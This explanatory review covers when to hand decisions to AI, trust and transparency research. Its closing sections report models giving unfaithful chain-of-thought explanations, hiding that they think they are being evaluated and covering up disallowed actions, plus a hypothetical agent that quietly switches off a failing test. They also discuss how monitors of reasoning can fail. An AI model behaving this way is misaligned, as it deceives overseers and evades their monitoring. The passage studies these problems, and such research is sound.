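To approximate this rule, they gave a neural network one output for each possible answer and an extra one, "defer". Each training example raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right. After many examples, "defer" has the highest score mainly where the expert is reliable and the network is not. Learning to answer and to defer together also lets a small network concentrate its capacity on the cases the expert finds hard.

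In one test, Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs that crowdworkers had labelled, and simulated an average worker with an accuracy of 95.2%. The network classified about 52% of the images with 99.2% accuracy and deferred to the worker on the rest. Overall accuracy rose to 96.3%. They also tried training one model to classify the images and another to predict the worker's success, and following whichever model gave the higher confidence. This gave 95.1%, no better than the worker alone.

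Comparing confidence can fail even when a person's confidence matches their overall accuracy. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that each of 100 scans is healthy and is right about 95 of them. If a machine disagrees about ten of these scans, including all five that the doctor got wrong, the doctor is right about only half of the disputed scans but still reports 95% confidence in each.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a broad version of this point for yes-or-no decisions. They studied fixed rules that combine the parties' probabilities into a decision, assuming that each party's probabilities match how often the outcomes occur in the long run. Any rule that never does worse than the least accurate party must, in effect, always follow the same party, except that another party may overrule it when completely certain. A supervisor who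 steps in only for obvious mistakes can therefore be safe. Any other rule needs independent predictions or data on how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Learning to defer uses such data, but the data describe particular experts at a particular time, so the learned division of work may no longer be best when the staff change.

### Whether people and machines do better together

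Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In the worked example, they would need to make fewer than 60 errors in total. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined how often this happens by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

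On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

In one experiment, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people working alone, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate and people were 81% accurate, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

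Part of the explanation may simply be that people in the hotel task had many more opportunities to override the AI wrongly than rightly. Cases in which only the person was wrong outnumbered cases in which only the AI was wrong by 18 in every 100. In the bird task, cases in which only the AI was wrong were more common, by 8 in 100. This can't account for everything, because the bird-watchers also scored higher than they did unaided, which they could do only by changing their minds in the right cases.

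The effect also depended on the task, with combinations showing losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and gains when they created something such as text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain was based on only 34 results, however, and was not statistically significant. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each party in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about people who review an AI's advice, but it provides little evidence about learning to defer.

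Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Again, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI each had their own part of the task. This fits the case for dividing the work, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division may not explain the better results.

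Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured something close to b and c. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. Only the people were right on 8.9% of questions (c), so only the model was right on about 28% (b). A supervisor who corrected every error in c would still do more harm than good if they wrongly overrode the model on more than about a third of the cases in b.

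Xu and colleagues used confidence to decide whose answer to take. The best combination reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Perfect selection would have reached about 78%. However, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tasks its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

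They also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. In the formula, the help reduced f but had little effect on s. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of the model's errors. Even so, the participants noticed some things the model missed. In one of the deception tasks, people were better than the model at recognising attempts to manipulate someone, though the model was better at detecting technical threats.

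Lipton's condition favours machines that make the same mistakes as people, while complementarity favours machines that make different ones. When the mistakes are the same, handing over control adds no new ones, but a human supervisor can't catch them. A supervisor could be valuable for a machine that makes different mistakes, but handing control to that machine could lead to errors that people would have avoided.

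Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analysed this for a person who must forecast a number without knowing how good the AI's forecasts are. In their basic model, the person can be sure of gaining from the AI only if

γ < δ × v

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person can safely assume. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. γ is the largest covariance the person must allow for between their own errors and the AI's, and v is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that comes from error. If the errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and any AI known to carry some information will help. If the errors tend to go together, the AI will help only if its forecasts are good or the person's are poor, and Byun and Wilder describe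 this as a move towards automation.

They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On questions about future events, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96, out of a maximum of 1, and combining the forecasts brought no measurable gain. On the results of social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the gain was small. The researchers also prompted the model to argue against the obvious answer or look for what people had missed, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 trials.

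### Severity, missing answers and changing skill

Counting errors treats all shared errors as equal. If a doctor prescribes a tenth too much of a drug and a program prescribes ten times too much, both are wrong, but the program's error is far worse. The case does not add to c, so Lipton's condition could hold even when handing over harms patients. Comparing costs solves this problem. If hᵢ is the cost of the person's answer on case i and mᵢ the cost of the machine's, the condition becomes mᵢ ≤ hᵢ for every case. Handing over is better on average if the sum of the mᵢ is below the sum of the hᵢ. The general version of Mozannar and Sontag's method accepts costs of this kind.

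Some tasks have no agreed right answer. Moderators disagree about whether a post is hateful, and managers disagree about which candidate is best. An operator can count how often the person and the machine differ but can't tell from this which of them was wrong, so b and c have no definite values. Even in medicine, the recorded answer may be a panel's opinion. Three radiologists agreed on the labels for the validation images in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Mozannar and Sontag used in one of their tests. If such a panel were wrong about an image and the machine right, the records would count an error against the machine, which could make c look larger than it is.

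Human skill also changes. Suppose a hospital hands over its routine scans, and its doctors lose practice and begin to make the 20 errors that only the machine used to make. Those errors are now shared, so c falls to zero and the machine meets Lipton's condition without improving. A fair comparison would use people who still do the task regularly. There is little experimental evidence on how fast such skills fade, and the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues does not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

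An agent's record under supervision can also mislead through an effect Azevedo calls masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who saw only the finished work might conclude that the agent no longer needed a reviewer. Without the reviewer, accuracy would fall to 67%. To estimate c, an organisation has to record the agent's proposals before anyone corrects them.

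### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity, where a human and an AI together outperform either alone, is a poor goal in itself. People can measure it only once they have the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whose judgement to follow on the patient in front of them. It may disappear when the software or the staff change. It is also purely relative, so a bad doctor and a bad program can achieve it and still perform badly together. Recording only whether a team achieved it leaves out how large the gain was and how much effort it took.

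Ferrario and colleagues propose that when a team of people and software has repeatedly done better at a task than either the people or the software alone, this is evidence that the team is a reliable process. A patient or regulator then has more reason to accept its results. The proposal draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The evidence is stronger if the gains are large, last through software updates, and do not depend on exhausting the people involved. Ferrario and colleagues also want to see results for separate groups of patients, because an overall gain can hide a loss for one group.

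They do not regard complementarity as necessary for reliability. If the software were perfect, no team could beat it, but a doctor who always followed it would be part of a perfectly reliable process. A record of complementarity therefore supports keeping the person involved but does not support letting the software act alone. If the software improves until the doctors no longer add anything, the hospital can no longer rely on evidence of complementarity and has to judge the software on its own record.

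## Trust, trustworthiness and the decision to hand over

Whether a system deserves trust is a separate question from whether people trust it. For example, a hospital might find from the software's record that some scans can safely be left unread. Its radiologists might still refuse to allow this, or they might have allowed it years earlier because they liked the software.

### When trust is warranted

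In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) use the word "contract" for anything a user trusts a system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. One contract for mammography software might be that it misses no more cancers than radiologists do, and another that it works equally well for women of every age. Software could keep the first and break the second, so a statement that a clinic trusts the software needs to specify what the clinic trusts it to do.

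A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust requires some risk, as in Lee and See's definition, so Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

They also argue that trusting a model to be correct means more than believing its accuracy is high. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right for 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 10% of the rest, and the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is only 50%, but a loan officer who knows about the difference can sensibly trust it on the first group. The officer needs a way to tell the cases the model gets right from the cases it gets wrong.

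On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a radiologist trusts a program because its display looks professional. If the program is also accurate, the radiologist's trust may match its capability, but the trust is unwarranted. If an update made the program less accurate and left the display alone, the radiologist would trust it just as much. Trust can therefore be calibrated at one moment by luck, but warranted trust should change when the system does.

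To test whether trust is warranted, researchers measure people's trust in a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Jacovi and colleagues treat the size of the change as a sign of how far the trust was warranted. That isn't quite right, because people can also overreact. An operator who abandons a good system after one trivial fault shows a large change in trust, but has not judged the system well. The test is most useful for detecting trust that does not respond to the system at all.

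Warranted trust can come from two sources. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, and users gain it only if they understand how the system actually reasons and find that this matches their own idea of how it should. Someone who knows no medicine could follow every step of a simple model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, but could not gain intrinsic trust in it, because they don't know what the steps should be. The doctors who read the asthma rule in the pneumonia project did know enough to judge it, and the rule contradicted what they expected. Their distrust was warranted, which Jacovi and colleagues regard as a good outcome when a system cannot fulfil its contract.

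Extrinsic trust is based on the system's behaviour, as shown by an expert's opinion, results from a system already in use, or a test on cases with known answers. For mammography software, a patient might rely on a regulator's assessment, a clinic on its monitoring data and an engineer on held-out scans. Their trust depends on the evaluation, which has to use cases like those the system will handle and measure the behaviour specified in the contract. The pneumonia networks, for example, passed a test that did not measure whether patients could safely go home.

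Intrinsic trust requires transparency but extrinsic trust does not, so if both kinds can be warranted, a system can deserve trust without being transparent. Transparency may still be the only way to detect some faults.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would object that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. They usually distinguish the two attitudes by how a person reacts to being let down. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives an example in the tradition of the philosopher Annette Baier. Suppose a colleague walks past your office just before noon every day, and you rely on this as your signal to go and teach. If the colleague stays at home one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint against them. If instead the colleague had promised to knock, and you trusted them to do it, you could reasonably feel betrayed when they forgot.

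*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. Trusting someone involves having confidence in them, believing they are competent and being vulnerable to what they do, all of which is possible with an AI system. But trust also involves a view of the other party's motives. On one theory, the person who trusts expects goodwill, while on another they expect the other party to honour an obligation and to take the blame if they fail. AI systems do not care that anyone is counting on them, and nobody can hold them responsible.

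A third theory treats trust as only a rational prediction that the other party will perform, and AI meets that requirement. Ryan replies that this theory describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff properly only for fear of legal sanctions. The women can predict the employer's behaviour and plan around it, but they would be wrong to call the employer trustworthy.

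Ryan's practical concern is responsibility. The European Commission's expert group on AI had applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan argues that calling the technology trustworthy makes it easier for those people and organisations to escape blame. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to say the car made its own decision.

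Nguyen argues that people can also trust objects, in the sense of being generally disposed not to question them. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped thinking about whether it will hold. A climber who doubts the rope may still have to rely on it, but will keep checking it. People need this kind of trust because they cannot check everything they depend on, including their own memory.

Nguyen argues that people who trust an object make it part of how they think and act. If it fails, they feel something like the betrayal a person feels when their own hands shake or their memory goes. Because they no longer check the object, they become more efficient but also more vulnerable. Nguyen therefore extends the idea of gullibility to technology. A person can be gullible in letting a search engine or fitness tracker direct their attention and goals without much thought, just as they can in believing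 a stranger too readily.

Nguyen and Ryan disagree less than they seem to. Nguyen accepts that theories about goodwill and commitment describe another real form of trust, and does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism. Ryan could accept that people stop questioning their tools, but would call this misplaced trust. They still disagree about whether the unquestioning attitude should count as trust, and whether calling it trust makes people forget who is responsible.

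The two views lead to different readings of the claim that operators should hand over control only to trustworthy systems. On Ryan's view, the claim should instead be that the system should be reliable and the people who built and deployed it should be trustworthy. A clinic would rely on its mammography software and trust the company to report problems with it. On Nguyen's view, an operator who routinely lets a system's output take effect, without thinking about checking it, already trusts the system. It would then be nearly true by definition that operators hand over control only to systems they trust, at least where the habit is settled. This would not apply to a radiologist who leaves some scans unread on a manager's orders and worries about them every evening.

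The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. She required an agent to have a will, but counted firms and government bodies as having one. It is unclear whether a coding agent has a will in this broad sense, and engineers calling it an "agent" does not settle the question.

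Other writers have proposed compromises. *Keep Trusting* defends the idea of trustworthy AI but treats trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) warns that restricting trust to agents also limits people's ability to distrust machines. *Before and beyond trust*, by Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, argues that public trust is the wrong foundation for medical AI.

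Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats reliance as the basic concept and trust as a quantity. Roughly, the less an operator monitors a system that they rely on appropriately, the more they trust it. The advantage is that researchers can observe monitoring, whereas they have to ask people about their attitudes.

### The pasteurisation experiments

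Some of the best-known evidence on how operators decide whether to hand over control comes from experiments with a simulated dairy plant. Operators could leave parts of the pasteurisation process to automatic controllers or run them by hand. The researchers could introduce faults whenever they liked, so the experiments came close to the test for warranted trust, which was proposed decades later.

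In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators' trust rested mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and controlled the plant by hand when they did not. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. When operators lost trust in one function of a component, they also trusted that component's other function less, but their trust in independent components in the same plant did not fall.

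The operators' judgment was mostly sound. Their trust responded to the machine's behaviour, and they did not distrust the whole plant because one part was faulty. It is less clear whether they were right to lose trust over harmless faults. Such a fault may be a sign of a worse one to come, but an operator who stops using a good controller because of it may do worse by hand.

When deciding whether to hand over control, operators consider how well they could do the task themselves as well as how much they trust the automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. An operator may use a controller they trust little if they expect to do even worse themselves, or work by hand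 despite trusting the controller a good deal if they are very sure of their own skill.

Lee fitted a time-series model, which takes into account how the ratings and choices change from one trial to the next. In a simplified form, such a model might be:

use of automation now = a × (use last time) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

The first term reflects the tendency to carry on as before. When trust exceeds self-confidence, the second is positive and moves the operator towards automatic control. The third allows for people who favour machines or manual work regardless of circumstances. Lee's model, which combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes to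 automation.

These figures are high for a study of human behaviour, though part of the fit may come from people repeating their earlier choices. The ratings also do not prove that trust caused the choices, since operators may have reported more trust in controllers because they were already using them.

In Lee's first experiment, operators' trust took several trials to adjust fully to a fault. In Lee's last experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray also found that higher trust went with less monitoring. An operator who trusts a controller too much is therefore less likely to see evidence that the trust is misplaced.

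Muir and Moray described trust as developing from faith, through dependability, to predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, a replication led by a different Lee, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed their procedure with undergraduates. Dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust, and it remained important throughout. Unlike the original operators, the students also used automatic control more than manual control. This may be because they grew up more used to automation, but the two groups could have differed in many other ways. The broad finding that competence matters still holds, but the order in which trust develops looks much less certain.

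### Reactions to errors

In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. In 2018, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly.

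The second finding matters for handing over control because being allowed to change the forecasts a little made people more willing to use the algorithm, even though they understood it no better than before. Keeping the changes small also limits the damage a person can do by wrongly overriding a good forecast.

However, people do not always overreact to errors. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten questions in each of three kinds of task. Participants either answered each question themselves or let an AI answer it. They then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

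Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change a person's estimate. In the version Biswas and colleagues used, the change is

(result − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of results seen so far, and n₀ is the number of results the person's initial opinion counts as. Suppose someone initially estimates the AI's accuracy at 60% and is as confident as if they had already seen nine results (n₀ = 9). If the AI gets the first question wrong, the estimate should fall by 0.6/10, or six percentage points. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have, which would be three points in this example.

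This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon algorithms as soon as the algorithms make a mistake, but the experiments measured different things. A person may lower their estimate of an algorithm's accuracy only slightly and still refuse to use it. The participants here also saw the right answer every time, so the AI's successes were as visible as its errors.

The experiment supports Lee's idea that people weigh the machine against themselves. A ten-point rise in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised by about 21% the odds that they would let it answer, while a ten-point rise in their confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. Both figures follow from the coefficients that Biswas and colleagues report for an analysis that included both beliefs.

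### Handing work to AI agents

Most of these experiments asked people to choose between a machine's answer and their own. People who use AI agents also have to decide which actions to approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

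Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that some users may have been changing the default to suit their preferences. The data measure how much people relied on the agent rather than how much they trusted it. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the share even if nobody's trust had changed.

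Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but those who have turned approvals off have to interrupt it, which could account for much of the rise. In Anthropic's classification, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

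The pasteurisation experiments suggest that people monitor automation less as their trust in it grows. Anthropic's figures do not contradict this, because they count interruptions, not the errors users failed to notice. If a user lets the agent run for half an hour and interrupts once, the logs cannot show whether the user read everything it did or just glanced at the screen at the right moment.

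In a smaller study, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people from an Italian technical university short videos and answers presented as coming from an AI. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do with a similar task in future. There were 392 trials.

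| Choice for a similar task | Trust rated 0–2 | Trust rated 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the AI's help | 88 | 26 |
| Use it, but check the output | 84 | 146 |
| Delegate fully | 3 | 45 |

Participants kept control in 172 of the 217 high-trust trials (79.3%), but 45 of the 48 choices to delegate fully were made in those trials. In this study, high trust was close to necessary for handing over control but far from sufficient. The participants only stated what they would do, and checking took them no time or effort. People with a deadline might check less.

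Whether people keep control may depend partly on the action itself. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send messages, for five everyday tasks, one of which was writing and sending an email to a professor. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust averaged 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email task and no more than 2.85 for any other.

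The students trusted the agent much more (3.80) when it picked out the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing. A mistake there could have lost them marks, so high stakes alone do not explain their reaction to the email. They could still check the agent's choice before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached someone else.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether an action can be undone and whether other people will see it, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. The email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70), so the quality of the emails may have contributed. However, every student mentioned that the agent sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out. The researchers use the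 term "delegation regret" for cases like this, in which a person wishes the agent had asked before acting, even if the work is good.

### Whether people make transparency a condition

None of these studies found people withholding control until they understood how a system worked. Lee's model fitted operators' choices well without any measure of their understanding of the controllers. Lee was not testing the effect of understanding, which may still have influenced the trust ratings. Claude Code users let the agent act without approval even though nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its outputs.

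People seem to want to know what a system is about to do. When Pochampally and colleagues asked the 20 students which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews of actions. The students also rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. This rating was lowest for the email task, at 3.20, but did not differ significantly between tasks. Their wish to approve actions, however, was much stronger for the email task. They appear to have wanted a chance to refuse an action, and a preview is useful mainly because it gives them that chance.

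Chiatti and colleagues also let some participants inspect and edit a graph of the objects and events in the video. These participants were more inclined to delegate, but their choices did not match their trust any more closely. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

The evidence is weakest for high-stakes decisions. It comes largely from studies of students, a simulated plant and software developers, who can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Pilots or surgeons might insist on understanding a system even though the people in these studies did not.

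Even if they did not insist on understanding, it could still be necessary, because trust also responds to things unrelated to whether a system deserves it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people whose opinion of the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about three points higher, although the AI's accuracy at one task did not predict its accuracy at another. Someone who had just watched it answer questions about pictures would have begun the grammar task expecting too much. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy, and another in which even data scientists came to trust models without good reason.

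A person may also make the opposite mistake, demanding an explanation because an unfamiliar machine makes them uneasy and turning down a system that would have done better than they could.

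## What transparency is and whether it improves reliance

Writers on AI have used "transparency" to describe very different things. For example, a radiologist who asks to understand a system might get the full arithmetic of a small model, a coloured patch on a scan, or a list of the examinations the software is about to clear. Each of these lets the radiologist do something different.

### Understanding a model, its parts or its training

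Lipton considers transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trains it. A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A checklist that adds one point for each of five symptoms is simulatable. A nurse can redo the sum at the bedside and will notice if the software has counted a symptom the patient does not have.

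Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A person could work through a very small neural network in an afternoon, but not a linear model with 50,000 inputs. Following one prediction can also be much easier than understanding the whole model. A decision tree can sort patients into 1,024 groups by asking ten yes-or-no questions about each patient, so a doctor could retrace one patient's path even if they couldn't keep the whole tree in mind.

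A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. The additive pneumonia model has this property, so its developers could find the asthma term and delete it. But the meaning of a part can depend on what else is in the model, as with the weight on sugar in Lipton's diabetes example. In another of Lipton's examples, the weight linking vaccination to flu can change sign if the model leaves out old age, infancy and weak immunity, perhaps because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

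Algorithmic transparency means understanding a model's training procedure. For linear models, engineers can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. This is reassuring for a hospital that wants to retrain a model automatically every month. Engineers have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Even for linear models, the guarantee does not ensure that the model learns sensible relationships. The pneumonia project trained its logistic regression with a well-understood procedure, and the model still learned that asthma lowered the risk of death.

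A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Lipton points out that linear models often match deep networks only after engineers have heavily transformed the inputs, and a doctor may not recognise the transformed inputs, while a deep network can work from the raw measurements. A vendor who calls a product transparent therefore needs to specify what people can understand about it.

### Explanations after the fact

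*A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, surveys the main techniques for producing post-hoc explanations. One of them, LIME, slightly changes the inputs of a single case many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula may be a good guide to the model's behaviour in that case but not in others.

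Another technique, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 10% with neither fever nor low oxygen, 20% with fever alone, 30% with low oxygen alone and 50% with both. Fever adds 10 percentage points if SHAP counts it before low oxygen and 20 if it counts it afterwards, so its share is the average, 15 points. Low oxygen's share is 25 points by the same method, and the two shares add up to the rise from 10% to 50%. The shares describe how the output depends on the inputs, but not what steps the model takes to get there or whether fever makes patients more likely to die.

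A rejected borrower can learn from a counterfactual explanation what change would have led to a loan. The borrower can act on that, but Wortman Vaughan and Wallach note that an engineer looking for a fault may find the explanation less useful. For images, developers often use saliency maps, or heat maps. Lipton warns that these maps are very local, and that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

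Wortman Vaughan and Wallach caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model behaves. Some techniques also give different explanations for similar cases that received similar predictions, so a radiologist who has studied ten heat maps may have learned little about how the software will treat the next scan.

### Showing what a system is doing

In human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, transparency is usually about what the system is doing now. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed an influential three-level model in 2014. The first level shows what the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve. The second adds the system's reasons, and the third adds what it expects to happen next and how uncertain it is. A coding agent's display, for example, might show which file the agent is editing at the first level, why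 at the second, and what test results it expects at the third.

Operators can use such a display without knowing anything about parameters. It gives them a chance to stop a bad action before it happens, which is what most of the students who used OpenClaw wanted from a preview.

How far an operator can believe a display depends on where its contents come from. A conventional autopilot's display takes the current mode from the program flying the aircraft. But when a language model gives a reason for an edit, the reason is more text from the same model, and it may have little to do with what caused the edit.

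### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Lipton describes a project in which one model chose actions and a second model explained the first model's strategy in words. The researchers trained the second model to produce explanations like those human players had given, so its explanations could sound sensible whether or not they matched what the first model was doing.

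Current language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether these steps accurately record the model's reasoning, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. In the 2025 experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

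*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes some models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options, then wrote a logical-sounding argument for the new choice. Others corrected a mistake internally but left it in the written steps, so those steps did not lead to the final answer.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning text, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it did not need that half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

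A model's written reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it to complete the task. A model that cannot do a long calculation internally has to write out the intermediate results, where a person can read them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful under these conditions. This is encouraging for supervision, since people often most want to monitor the hardest tasks. But it also means that written reasoning may become less dependable as models need it less.

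That seems to be happening. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Lie to Me* distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out important factors. For example, a coding agent might accurately describe how it repaired a function but not mention that it also switched off a failing test. A supervisor who read only that description would find nothing wrong.

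### How well researchers understand large models

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can look inside the model. Its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says the team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's team, had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

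Researchers at Anthropic have also developed a way to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to recover the activation from the description alone:

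activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. A description that leaves out most of what the activation contains will score badly, because the second copy will have too little information to reconstruct it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An auditor who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed them.

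The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on phrases that allow a good reconstruction but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and checked the audit's findings with independent methods. Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because written reasoning may become a poorer guide.

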